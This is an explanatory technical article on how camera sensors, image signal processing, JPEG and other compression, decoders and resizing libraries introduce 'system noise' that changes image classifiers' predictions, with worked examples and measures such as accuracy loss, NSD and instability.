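# System noise in image classification: how sensors, compression and software pipelines change what a network sees

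## What system noise is and how it differs from attacks and natural corruptions

System noise is any change in an image classifier's input or computation caused by the equipment and software that handle the picture, rather than by the scene or an attacker. An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a label such as "water bottle". Before the network receives those numbers, a sensor measures them, a chip corrects them, an encoder compresses them, a decoder rebuilds them and a resizing routine averages them. Each step has several versions, which can produce slightly different numbers. As a result, two phones running the same network can photograph the same bottle and label it differently.

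### From the sensor to the label

When a phone takes a photo, light passes through the lens and the sensor measures it at each pixel, always with a little random error. That error alone can change the label a network gives the photo. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021) fixed a Samsung phone in place and took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, labelled one picture "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

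An image signal processor (ISP), made up of hardware and software in the camera, turns the sensor's raw readings into a viewable picture. It fills in the colours that each pixel did not record, corrects colour and lens errors, and suppresses noise. Many phone makers buy parts of this processing from outside vendors, so phones with similar cameras can render the same scene quite differently. The phone then compresses the picture, for example as a JPEG or in the newer HEIF format, which saves space but usually loses some detail.

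Before a network can classify the saved file, a decoder has to turn it back into pixel values. Decoders differ partly because some simplify the arithmetic to run faster. Many hardware decoders also output brightness separately from colour (the YUV format). Most networks expect red, green and blue values, and converting from YUV does not give exactly the values that decoding directly to red, green and blue would.

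Resizing comes next, since a network normally accepts images of one size. A common procedure, which *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) follows, shrinks the shorter edge to 256 pixels, cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre and rescales the values with fixed constants. The same paper uses other constants for some models of the CLIP type, which learn from images paired with text, so the constants have to match the model. Interpolation is the rule a resizing routine uses to compute new pixels from old ones, and two libraries can implement the same rule differently. Resizing can also erase the difference between two images entirely. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) studies pairs of distinct images that deployed resizing code turns into exactly the same array of numbers, so no network can tell them apart.

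The network then takes this array as input. Most of the evidence on system noise concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The two main designs are the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies small learned filters across the whole image, and the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. Hardware can alter the computation in either design, for instance by storing numbers in 16 or 8 bits when training used 32. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which this prediction is correct.

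### How the term arose

In measurement, a systematic error is an inaccuracy built into the measuring system rather than one that arises by chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to classifiers in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*. They argued that robustness research had studied deliberate attacks and natural degradation such as blur but had neglected the software around the network. For example, engineers who train a network in PyTorch, a widely used framework, usually decode and resize images with the Pillow library. The device that later runs the network may not support Pillow, and the substitute may be unable to reproduce its output exactly. To measure the consequences, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that passes the same pictures through three decoders and six resizing methods. They presented the work at a workshop on adversarial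 learning in October 2021, which may explain why the abstract refers to "adversarial examples caused by systematic error" even though no attacker is involved.

In the same year, *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a large benchmark, included "system noise" as its third noise type, beside adversarial and natural noise. It adopted ImageNet-S and counted seven resizing modes. *SysNoise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine learning systems conference MLSys, then widened the idea to cover three stages of the pipeline: preparing the input, running the network and processing its output. It added colour conversion, numerical precision and the treatment of image borders inside the network to the original decoders and resizers. All three papers share several authors, so the terminology comes largely from one group of researchers. It also remains inconsistent. *RobustMQ*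 (2023), a benchmark for networks with compressed weights, uses both "system noises" and "systematic noises" in the same paragraph.

In this line of work the noise is a mismatch. A team trains with one implementation and deploys with another, and the training pipeline serves as the reference. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) gives a compact definition of a closely related idea. An inconsistency occurs when

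$$y^{\phi_b}(x) \neq y^{\phi_d}(x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $\phi_b$ the reference software and hardware, $\phi_d$ the deployed version, and the saved weights, the image and the decision rule all stay the same. The definition asks only whether the two answers agree. Both may be wrong.

Cidon and colleagues had asked more broadly why classifications differ between phones. The candidate causes they considered include the sensor, the ISP, compression, the operating system and the processor. None of these is defined by comparison with a training pipeline, and sensor noise has no "correct" implementation to deviate from. Below, "system noise" has this broad sense, which includes sensor noise and compression, and "the narrow sense" means only a mismatch between the training and deployment implementations. The evidence covers both, but the remedies may differ, because an engineer can in principle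 remove a mismatch by shipping the same decoder everywhere but cannot remove a sensor's randomness that way.

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) studies faults that arise when a model moves between systems, and its notation helps to sort them. The released network computes $f_\theta(z)$, where $z$ is the prepared image and $\theta$ the stored weights. After the move, it receives $\tau(z)$ instead of $z$ and its weights become $\phi(\theta)$, so it computes $f_{\phi(\theta)}(\tau(z))$. Differences between cameras, file formats, decoders and resizers belong in $\tau$, and rounding the weights belongs in $\phi$. A change in how the network treats image borders internally fits neither, because it alters $f$ itself.

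### Adversarial, natural and system noise compared

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, smaller than some bound $\epsilon$, that someone has computed to make a network err. Natural corruptions are degradations such as fog, blur or snow. Tang and colleagues compare both with system noise on five characteristics.

| Characteristic | Adversarial | Natural | System |
|---|---|---|---|
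| Depends on the model | Yes | No | No |
| Visible to people | No | Yes | No |
| Frequency | Low | High | High |
| Independent of the image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computational cost | High | Middle | Low |

The table describes general tendencies reasonably well. An attacker with full access typically follows the network's own gradients (the directions in which small pixel changes raise its error) over many steps, which takes a lot of computation and produces a perturbation fitted to one network and one picture. Swapping a decoder takes one line of code and affects every picture. But the table doesn't work as a set of definitions, because nearly every row has an exception.

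The three categories overlap most clearly in how they depend on the model. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) notes that "universal" adversarial perturbations transfer across both images and models. Tang and colleagues class ImageNet-A as natural, but its makers selected its photographs against particular models by removing those that certain ResNet-50 networks (a standard CNN) labelled correctly. Some system noise also requires a particular kind of network. *SysNoise* tests one border rule that exists only in networks with max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window.

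Visibility is little better as a way to distinguish system noise. Wang and colleagues say that systematic noise changes pixel values by at most one, which is at least plausible for decoders but not true of resizing in general. In their own demonstration, they shrank an artificial 6-by-6 pattern to 3 by 3 with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Pillow returned an all-black image, and OpenCV, another common library, returned an all-white one. Real photographs show far smaller differences. But gross errors in the pipeline also happen, and the faults in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* include an inverted image and one rotated by 90 degrees. Anyone who looked would notice these faults, but in practice nobody looks at the array that enters the network.

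The row on independence from the image doesn't distinguish a routine from the effect of replacing it. A resizing routine applies the same rule to every picture, but the change from replacing it varies with the picture. Ignoring rounding, the common routines are linear, so the noise from replacing routine $R_B$ with $R_A$ is $(R_A - R_B)x$. On a blank wall this is zero, since both routines average equal values and return that value. At an edge they weight the light and dark sides differently, so their results differ. This fits the pixel maps in *SysNoise*, where differences from resizing often follow the edges and corners of objects. *SysNoise* also marks colour conversion and numerical precision as dependent on the input, whereas RobustART marks system noise as a whole as independent of the image.

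Tang and colleagues rate frequency without giving counts, so the frequency row records a judgement, though probably a sound one. The cost row rates the effort of producing the noise for a test. Its low rating fits only software swaps; Cidon and colleagues, for example, had to take 68,125 photographs.

The line between natural corruptions and system noise is the least clear. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of natural corruptions, which has 15 types of degradation. They include snow and fog, but also JPEG compression, shot noise (random variation in a sensor's reading caused by the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. The last three are system noise on the broad definition. The test images are also saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so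 all of them, including those with snow, contain some compression.

Other papers divide the field differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls added noise, simulated weather and attacks "synthetic", and keeps "natural" for variation that occurs in real datasets. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) names two main branches, adversarial and natural, with no third branch for equipment. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat numerical precision. *SysNoise* counts the move to 8-bit numbers as noise, whereas *RobustMQ* takes the low-precision network as the model under test and varies the decoder and resizer.

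The lines between these categories are therefore conventions, and a result filed under "natural corruption" may be evidence about cameras and file formats. Classifying a perturbation by its cause works better than classifying it by its appearance, but some cases are still ambiguous. For example, the medical study quoted above searches for a small perturbation that changes the deployed system's answer but not the reference system's. The perturbation is computed on purpose, as in an attack, but it works only because the two systems differ.

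A more reliable way to distinguish them is by what a test measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the most damaging small change. Tests of system noise in the narrow sense can measure both the average and the worst case, because there are few enough common decoders and resizers to try them all. *SysNoise* therefore reports a mean and a maximum. A company that knows which chip its product will use needs only the result for that chip. *SysNoise* treats the noise as random on the grounds that training a separate model for every piece of hardware is impractical.

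### Accuracy loss, NSD and instability

The simplest measure is accuracy loss, in percentage points:

$$\Delta \mathrm{ACC} = \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{training pipeline}} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{changed pipeline}}$$

A positive value means the change did harm. The value can also be slightly negative when the new pipeline happens to suit the network better.

RobustART summarises many pipelines at once with the negative standard deviation (NSD). If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are a model's accuracies across the decoders and resizing methods, then

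$$\mathrm{NSD} = -\sigma(a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

Accuracies of 76, 75 and 74% give an NSD of −1 (using the sample formula, which divides by $n-1$). A value closer to zero means a steadier model. NSD measures only steadiness, so a network that scores 40% under every pipeline has a perfect NSD of zero.

Both measures work on totals and can miss disagreement about individual pictures. For this reason Cidon and colleagues introduced instability, the share of images that at least one device classifies correctly and at least one other classifies wrongly:

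$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, i, j \in P : \hat{y}_i = y \ \wedge\ \hat{y}_j \neq y\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of images, $P$ the set of devices or pipelines, $y$ the true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction on device $i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

If phone A classifies images 1 to 6 out of ten correctly, and phone B classifies images 1 to 5 and image 7 correctly, both score 60%, so the accuracy loss and the NSD between them are zero. Yet they disagree on images 6 and 7, so the instability is 20%. For any two devices A and B, if $p$ is the share of images that only A gets right and $q$ is the share that only B gets right, the accuracy loss in going from A to B is $p - q$ and the instability is $p + q$.

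Images 8 to 10, which both phones get wrong, count as stable even if the label is "bubble" on A and "lighter" on B. Cidon and colleagues leave such cases out because it is hard to call one wrong label more wrong than another. The flip probability that Hendrycks and Dietterich use on sequences of slightly altered images counts every change of label, regardless of the true label, so the two measures can differ widely for a model that is often wrong.

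Instability also depends on the number of phones compared, since adding a phone can make more images unstable but can't make an unstable image stable. If the example included a phone C that was right on images 1 to 4, 8 and 9, it would also score 60%, but only images 1 to 4 and image 10 would remain stable, and instability would rise from 20% to 50%. A figure for five phones is therefore not comparable with a figure for two. Some instability can also occur within a single phone. The two pictures of the water bottle, both taken with the same phone, would count as one unstable image. Any figure for several phones should therefore be reported with the figure for repeated shots with one phone.

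## What the camera and the file format do to an image

### From photons to a raw number

During an exposure, photons strike each pixel of the sensor and release electrons in the silicon. The circuitry turns the collected charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole number. Each step adds some error. The European Machine Vision Association's Standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021), which manufacturers use to describe their cameras, sets out the usual model of that error.

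Some of the error comes from the light itself and would occur even with a perfect sensor. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel catches varies between exposures even under steady light. This variation is called photon noise, or shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects $\mu_e$ electrons on average has shot noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu_e}$ electrons.

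The circuits add read noise, which is the same size whether the pixel is bright or dark. Rounding then shifts each value by up to half a digital level in either direction, and since every shift in that range is about equally likely, its variance is 1/12 of a squared level. The three errors are independent, so their variances add:

$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2\left(\mu_e + \sigma_d^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

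Here $\sigma_y$ is the noise in the raw number, $K$ the number of digital levels per electron and $\sigma_d$ the read noise in electrons.

*Precision multi-band photometry with a DSLR camera* (2015) gives 2.62 electrons as the limit that one camera's read noise approaches at high ISO, so 3 electrons is a realistic figure. With that read noise, and ignoring rounding, a pixel with a signal of 100 electrons has noise of $\sqrt{100 + 9} \approx 10.4$ electrons, and a pixel with 10,000 has $\sqrt{10{,}000 + 9} \approx 100$. The bright pixel has more noise, but its noise is 1% of the signal, compared with about 10% for the dark one, so noise affects dark areas most. Read noise adds little to the total in either case. It exceeds shot noise only when the signal is below 9 electrons, and at 4 electrons the total noise (3.6) nearly equals the signal.

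Heat also frees electrons, and the circuits count these along with the ones freed by light. This dark current adds electrons in proportion to exposure time, and their number fluctuates at random, as the light does. If it contributes 16 electrons on average, the noise of the 100-electron pixel rises from 10.4 to about 11.2. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, give the traditional rule that the dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C rise in temperature. EMVA has dropped a formula of this kind from its standard because many modern CMOS sensors (the dominant type) do not follow it. Konnik and Welsh also include dark-current noise and rounding in read noise, so published read-noise figures are not always comparable.

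Unlike shot noise, fixed-pattern noise stays the same from one picture to the next, so averaging many shots from one phone won't remove it. It arises because pixels differ slightly in the value they give in darkness and in their sensitivity to light. Konnik and Welsh put the typical variation in sensitivity at 1 to 2%. At 1%, the variation amounts to 1 electron for a signal of 100 electrons and 100 electrons for a signal of 10,000, where it equals the shot noise. The pattern differs even between two phones of the same model, so investigators can use it to identify a camera.

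The simple formula starts to fail in very dark scenes. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, measured the noise of several cameras and found that read noise has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. They also found that pixel values shift together across whole rows, which leaves horizontal stripes, and that the average error differs between colours, which tints the picture. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) still builds on the same division into shot, read, banding and rounding noise. Treating noise as independent from pixel to pixel is therefore a good approximation for raw data in ordinary light, but not in near-darkness.

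### ISO, shutter speed and aperture

Shutter speed and aperture change how much light reaches the sensor. Halving the exposure time halves the signal, so the dark pixel above would collect 50 electrons with noise of 7.7, and its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 9.6 to 6.5. A higher F-number means a narrower aperture, and going from F/2 to F/4 lets in a quarter of the light. A long exposure blurs anything that moves, and a wide aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. *Towards Controllable Real Image Denoising with Camera Parameters* (Oh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) notes that most phones have a fixed aperture. Their automatic exposure can therefore adjust only shutter speed and ISO.

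ISO sets the amplification and doesn't change the light. A higher ISO amplifies the signal by the same factor as the noise, so amplified noise doesn't explain why high-ISO pictures are grainy, though that is the usual explanation and appears in course slides from Hacettepe University. *Noise-Optimal Capture for High Dynamic Range Photography* (Hasinoff, Durand and Freeman, 2010) separated the noise that enters before the amplifier from the noise that enters after it, and showed that at a fixed exposure time, a higher ISO gives a better signal-to-noise ratio until the pixel saturates.

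Suppose the noise before the amplifier is 3 electrons and the noise after it is equivalent to 20 electrons at ISO 100. The 100-electron pixel then has total noise of $\sqrt{100 + 9 + 400} \approx 22.6$ electrons. At ISO 800 the amplifier makes the signal eight times larger before the later noise enters, so that noise is equivalent to only 2.5 electrons and the total falls to about 10.7. The benefit varies a lot between cameras. For the darkest areas, Hasinoff and colleagues calculated a potential gain of 19.7 decibels (nearly a tenfold better ratio) for one large-sensor Canon and 2.2 decibels for a compact camera. These cameras date from 2004 to 2008, so the figures are old.

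Oh and colleagues, by contrast, show example photographs in which noise grows relative to the signal as ISO rises and the other settings stay the same. The two results are probably compatible. People and automatic exposure programs choose a high ISO when there is little light, and the lack of light makes the picture noisy. A high ISO in a photo's metadata is therefore a good sign of noise, even though it is mostly not the cause.

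### How the image signal processor reshapes the noise

A common order for the ISP's stages is demosaicing, white balance, denoising, tone curve and sharpening. The order varies between manufacturers, as Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) note in *RAW-Adapter*. Manufacturers tune the stages for human viewers, not for networks.

**Demosaicing.** Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it records only one colour. In the usual Bayer pattern, every square of four pixels has two green, one red and one blue. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, which makes the noise in nearby pixels correlated. In the simplest method, the missing green value at a red pixel is the average of the four green pixels around it. If those four have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/2$ and a correlation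 of 0.5 with the noise in each of the four. The green values therefore form a checkerboard of noisier and less noisy pixels, an effect that *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) also describes.

Real demosaicing methods are more elaborate, but measurements agree with the arithmetic. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) reports that artificial independent noise has almost no correlation between neighbouring pixels before demosaicing and a strong correlation afterwards. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) concludes that drawing noise separately for each pixel is enough to imitate raw data but not finished pictures. *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) finds that the spatial correlation is much the same across camera types and ISO settings, although the amount of noise varies with both.

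To correct white balance, the ISP multiplies each colour channel by its own constant so that grey objects look grey under yellow or blue light. This multiplies the noise in each channel by the same constant, so the channels end up with different amounts of noise. The ISP then applies a colour matrix, specific to the camera model, that computes each output colour as a weighted sum of all three inputs. Noise in a red reading therefore also reaches the green and blue outputs.

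**Denoising.** Many cameras denoise before demosaicing. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) describes this as common practice, because raw noise is still uncorrelated and easier to remove. Denoising works better on plain surfaces than on edges. Suppose a denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of the similar pixels in a 5-by-5 window. On a blank wall, all 25 pixels are similar, and averaging them reduces independent noise to a fifth of its original strength. On a wire one pixel wide, only 5 are similar, and the same noise falls to 45%, more than twice what remains on the wall. The windows of two adjacent wall pixels share 20 of their 25 pixels, so the remaining noise has a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring pixels and looks like faint blotches instead of grain. Strong denoising also removes real texture.

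**Tone curve.** Raw values are proportional to light, but screens and file formats use a curve that brightens the shadows, typically by scaling each value to between 0 and 1 and raising it to a power such as 1/2.2. Because the curve is steep near black, it magnifies noise there. If white corresponds to 20,000 electrons, the noise of the 100-electron pixel becomes about 1.1 levels on a 0-to-255 scale, and that of the 10,000-electron pixel about 0.85. The bright pixel had ten times as much noise as the dark one in the raw data, but after the curve it has less. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, followed the noise of a Canon camera through its pipeline and also found that noise rose steadily with brightness before the tone curve but not after it.

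**Sharpening.** A sharpening routine compares each pixel with the average of its surroundings and exaggerates the difference. With a 3-by-3 average and a strength of 1, an edge between values of 100 and 140 becomes one between about 87 and 153. The same operation nearly doubles any noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Many routines skip small differences to keep plain areas smooth, so they amplify noise mainly near edges. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) counts both sharpening and the clipping of out-of-range values as new sources of noise.

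Denoising and sharpening therefore both concentrate the remaining noise at edges. The strength of this effect depends on the ISP's settings. A camera that does little denoising or sharpening will leave its noise spread more evenly.

### What JPEG throws away

JPEG compression starts by converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is a weighted sum, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, and the colour channels record how far blue and red differ from it. People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so most encoders then apply chroma subsampling, which keeps every brightness value but often only one value per colour channel for each square of four pixels. This reduces 12 numbers to 6 before the main compression begins.

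The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

$$F(k,l) = \alpha(k)\,\alpha(l)\sum_{m=0}^{7}\sum_{n=0}^{7} f(m,n)\cos\frac{(2m+1)\pi k}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)\pi l}{16}$$

Here $f(m,n)$ is the value at row $m$ and column $n$ of the block, $\alpha(0) = \sqrt{1/8}$, and $\alpha = 1/2$ otherwise. Each of the 64 coefficients $F(k,l)$ measures how strongly one wave pattern is present. $F(0,0)$ gives the overall brightness of the block, and higher values of $k$ and $l$ correspond to finer patterns. A block uniformly 8 levels above mid-grey has $F(0,0) = 64$ and zeros everywhere else. So far, the only losses are tiny rounding errors.

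The main loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. The steps are usually larger for fine ripples, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 18 becomes $18/16 = 1.125$, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores it as 16. With a step of 40, it becomes $18/40 = 0.45$, which rounds to 0, and the ripple disappears. Because the DCT preserves total squared error, an error of 2 in one coefficient changes the 64 pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.25 levels, and an error of 18 changes them by 2.25.

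Finally, the encoder arranges the coefficients in zigzag order, which groups the many zeros together, and compresses them losslessly by giving common values short codes. A decoder undoes these steps in reverse order.

Quantisation usually reduces noise. Bammey and colleagues found less noise after JPEG compression, mainly because small coefficients for fine ripples round to zero and because the colour space changes. But rounding can also magnify a small difference. If a coefficient is 18 in one photo and sensor noise raises it to 21 in a second photo of the same scene, a quantisation step of 40 turns the 18 into 0 and the 21 into 40. The difference grows from 3 to 40, which is about 5 levels in a typical pixel of the block.

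Compression also seems to make noise more correlated across colour channels. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) isolated the noise by averaging 20 shots of a still scene and subtracting the average from a single noisy shot. The correlation between colour channels was about 0.09 in a PNG file and 0.5 in a JPEG. In the raw data, the correlation between two sub-images was about 0.002. One likely reason is that JPEG stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so most of the noise that survives is in brightness, which all three channels share. However, the measurement used an extreme ISO of 409,600, and ordinary photos may give different numbers.

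PNG avoids these losses. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the prediction errors exactly, which preserves whatever the ISP produced, including the noise, but makes files larger. WebP has a lossless and a lossy mode. The lossy mode predicts each block from parts of the picture it has already coded, then transforms and quantises only the difference. HEIF is a container that usually holds pictures compressed with the HEVC video standard, which also predicts first but can vary the size of its blocks. Lossy WebP and HEVC tend to give smaller files than JPEG at similar quality. All three discard different detail, so a network receives slightly different inputs when the same photo is saved as JPEG, lossy WebP and HEIF.

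### Why Gaussian noise on a finished picture is not sensor noise

The easiest way to simulate a noisy camera is to add an independent random number from a bell curve to every value in a finished picture. A real camera adds its noise before demosaicing, denoising, the tone curve and compression, which change the noise's strength, shape and location. Kamann and Rother (2019) criticise the simple method for this reason in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. Their alternative adds brightness and colour noise in a linear colour space and makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones.

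The correlation between neighbouring pixels matters because a classifier's software normally shrinks the photo first. If shrinking averages 16 pixels into one, independent noise falls to a quarter of its strength. If the noise comes in blotches of 2 by 2 pixels, those 16 pixels contain only 4 independent values, and the noise falls only to half. Two photos with equal noise at full size can therefore differ twofold in noise when they reach the network. Shrinking does not reduce noise that a tester adds afterwards.

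A better simulation adds noise to raw data and then runs the rest of the pipeline. Bammey and colleagues did this with a thousand raw photographs. They halved the resolution to suppress the existing noise and erase the original colour pattern, added noise whose variance grew linearly with brightness, and then applied demosaicing, a tone curve and JPEG compression. Wei and colleagues found good evidence that the raw part of such a simulation can be accurate. They trained denoising networks only on synthetic noise from their sensor model, and on real dark photographs these networks matched and sometimes beat networks trained on real pairs of noisy and clean shots.

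The ISP is harder to imitate because commercial ones are mostly secret. Starting from a finished photo is harder still, because clipping and rounding have already destroyed part of the raw signal. Adding Gaussian noise to finished photos remains an easy way to test a network's robustness to fine, even grain, but the strength of that noise doesn't correspond to any particular ISO setting or light level.

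## How decoders, resizing code and hardware arithmetic differ

### Why one JPEG has several correct decodings

A JPEG file stores rounded DCT coefficients, and a decoder computes pixels from them. Any two decoders should recover the same coefficients, but they can differ in how they compute the inverse DCT, enlarge the colour channels, and convert the result to red, green and blue.

The inverse DCT adds up the 64 wave patterns of a block, each weighted by its coefficient. Exact arithmetic would be slow, so decoders approximate. A fast routine may store √2 as 362/256, or 1.4140625, while a more precise one stores 11,585/8,192, or 1.4141846 (the true value is 1.4142136). Rounding pixel values to whole numbers removes most of these errors, but not when the exact value is close to a rounding boundary. If the exact brightness is 100.49, an error of +0.02 changes the rounded value from 100 to 101.

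The manual of libjpeg-turbo, an open-source library that many programs use to read JPEGs, lists an accurate integer method, a fast integer method and a floating-point method. For files saved at quality 85 or below, the fast method's output looks the same or nearly the same as the accurate method's. At quality 97, the fast method generally lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 4 to 6 decibels, so the typical error is 1.6 to 2 times as large. The integer methods should give the same result on every machine, but the floating-point method may not, because processors round differently.

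The fast method made sense in 1991, when a PC needed minutes to decode a one-megapixel picture. Today it saves about 5 to 15% of the time on some processors and almost nothing on recent Intel-type chips, but it hasn't disappeared. Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* that TensorFlow (Google's machine learning framework) used the fast or the accurate method depending on the system. The same line of code could therefore give different pixels on two computers.

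Colour can cause larger differences. After chroma subsampling, a typical JPEG holds only a quarter of the values in each colour channel, so the decoder fills in the rest. The simple "box" method copies each stored value to a square of four pixels. The "triangle" method, which libjpeg-turbo calls fancy upsampling and uses by default, blends neighbouring values. According to Tao's *JPEG Chroma Upsampling*, each new value along a row is three parts the nearest stored value and one part the next nearest. In two dimensions, the four nearest stored values get weights of 9, 3, 3 and 1.

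Suppose the channel that records redness jumps from 128 to 168 at the edge of an object. The box method gives 128, 128, 168, 168 across the edge, and the triangle method gives 128, 138, 158, 168. The decoder multiplies this channel by 1.402 when it computes red, so the two decodings differ by about 14 levels of red at the pixel on each side of the edge, though both count as correct. Wang and colleagues' one-level limit for such changes may hold for rounding in the inverse DCT, but it doesn't hold for decoders that fill in colour differently. Tao found the difference hard to see in three example pictures.

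You can't tell from a library's name how it decodes JPEGs. Pillow normally uses libjpeg-turbo, as do many builds of OpenCV, so the two can return identical pixels. But *Reading and saving image files with Python, OpenCV (imread, imwrite)*, on note.nkmk.me, explains that OpenCV's JPEG code varies with version and platform. According to OpenCV's notes, reproduced by the robotics project WPILib, the optional macOS image readers give different pixel values. The output of libjpeg-turbo is nearly always the same as that of version 6b of the older libjpeg, but according to libjpeg-turbo's documentation, users shouldn't expect it to match version 8, which handles reduced-resolution colour through the DCT itself. FFmpeg, a video tool, has its own JPEG decoder and usually outputs YUV values, which a separate component converts.

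DALI, the image-loading library from the chip maker NVIDIA, can decode the same image differently depending on which processor it uses. According to NVIDIA's documentation, one DALI decoder uses libjpeg-turbo on the main processor and a different library, nvJPEG, on the graphics processor. Fancy upsampling is off by default on the graphics processor, so switching processors changes the colours along edges. This is a likely reason why Wang and colleagues found that DALI decoded images differently from Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, which gave nearly identical results. On one generation of NVIDIA chips, DALI also sends about 65% of the image data to a dedicated decoding circuit and handles the rest elsewhere, so different hardware may decode two images in the same batch.

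Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, compared how Pillow and OpenCV decoded a picture and found that the differences lay along edges. They attributed some of the differences to inconsistent colour conversion. They thickened and rescaled the differences to make them visible in print, so their figure is good evidence of where the decoders' outputs differed but not of how much.

Decoders can also treat the file's metadata differently. Phones often store a photo sideways, with a metadata tag that records its correct orientation. DALI rotates the image to match the tag by default, whereas Pillow leaves the pixels as stored unless the programmer requests the rotation. Switching a pipeline from DALI to Pillow can therefore feed the network sideways pictures, a much larger change than any rounding error.

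### Interpolation and antialiasing

If a resizer shrinks a row of eight pixels, 0 0 255 0 0 0 0 0, to two, each output pixel has to represent four source pixels.

**Nearest-neighbour** interpolation copies only one source pixel for each output pixel. OpenCV takes the first pixel of each group of four, so its first output is 0. Pillow uses the centre of the group, which falls on the boundary between the second and third pixels, and takes the third, so its first output is 255. In a twofold reduction, OpenCV keeps the first pixel of every pair and Pillow keeps the second. On stripes one pixel wide, the two libraries therefore produce opposite colours, which fits the all-white and all-black results that Wang and colleagues got from their artificial pattern.

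Bilinear interpolation averages the source pixels around a point, giving closer ones more weight. The textbook version, which OpenCV follows, uses only the two nearest pixels in a row, or the four nearest in an image. The centre of the first output pixel lies halfway between the second and third source pixels, so OpenCV returns their average, (0 + 255)/2 = 127.5, or about 128.

Pillow averages over a window whose width is proportional to the reduction. For a fourfold reduction, a source pixel at distance $d$ from the centre gets the weight $1 - d/4$, and pixels four or more away get none. For the first output, the first six pixels have weights of 0.625, 0.875, 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 3.5. The bright pixel's share is 0.875/3.5, or a quarter, so the first output is about 64. The bright pixel also contributes 0.125/3.5 of its value to the second output, which is 9.

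**Bicubic** interpolation fits a smooth curve through four pixels along each axis, 16 in total. The curve gives slightly negative weights to the outer pixels, which sharpens edges but can push values below 0 or above 255, where the software has to clip them. OpenCV and Pillow use differently shaped curves, with parameters of −0.75 and −0.5 respectively.

**Area** interpolation takes the plain average of all the pixels each output pixel covers. OpenCV offers it under that name, and Pillow's "box" filter does the same thing here.

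| Method | OpenCV | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0, 0 | 255, 0 |
| Bilinear | 128, 0 | 64, 9 |
| Bicubic | 151, 0 | 66, 6 |
| Area / box | 64, 0 | 64, 0 |

This account matches Pillow's documentation, which specifies interpolation over "all pixels that may contribute to the output value" for resizing and fixed neighbourhoods of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels for other transformations. Pillow 2.7.0 introduced the wider average for bilinear and bicubic shrinking, and its release notes describe the earlier quality as close to that of nearest-neighbour. Upgrading from an earlier version was therefore a source of system noise.

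The wider average is a form of antialiasing. A method that samples only a few pixels turns detail too fine for the output into false patterns. If the bright pixel in the example moves to the first position, OpenCV's bilinear output drops from 128 to 0, while Pillow's drops only from 64 to 46. A small camera movement can therefore change the result much more without antialiasing.

The resizing method also determines how much sensor noise remains. If the noise is independent between pixels and the picture is shrunk fourfold along each side, nearest-neighbour resizing leaves the noise at full strength. OpenCV's bilinear method averages 4 of every 16 pixels, which halves the noise. Area averaging cuts it to a quarter of its original strength, and Pillow's bilinear method to about 16%. A network trained on pictures resized with Pillow may therefore receive noisier ones if it is deployed with OpenCV,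 even if the camera stays the same.

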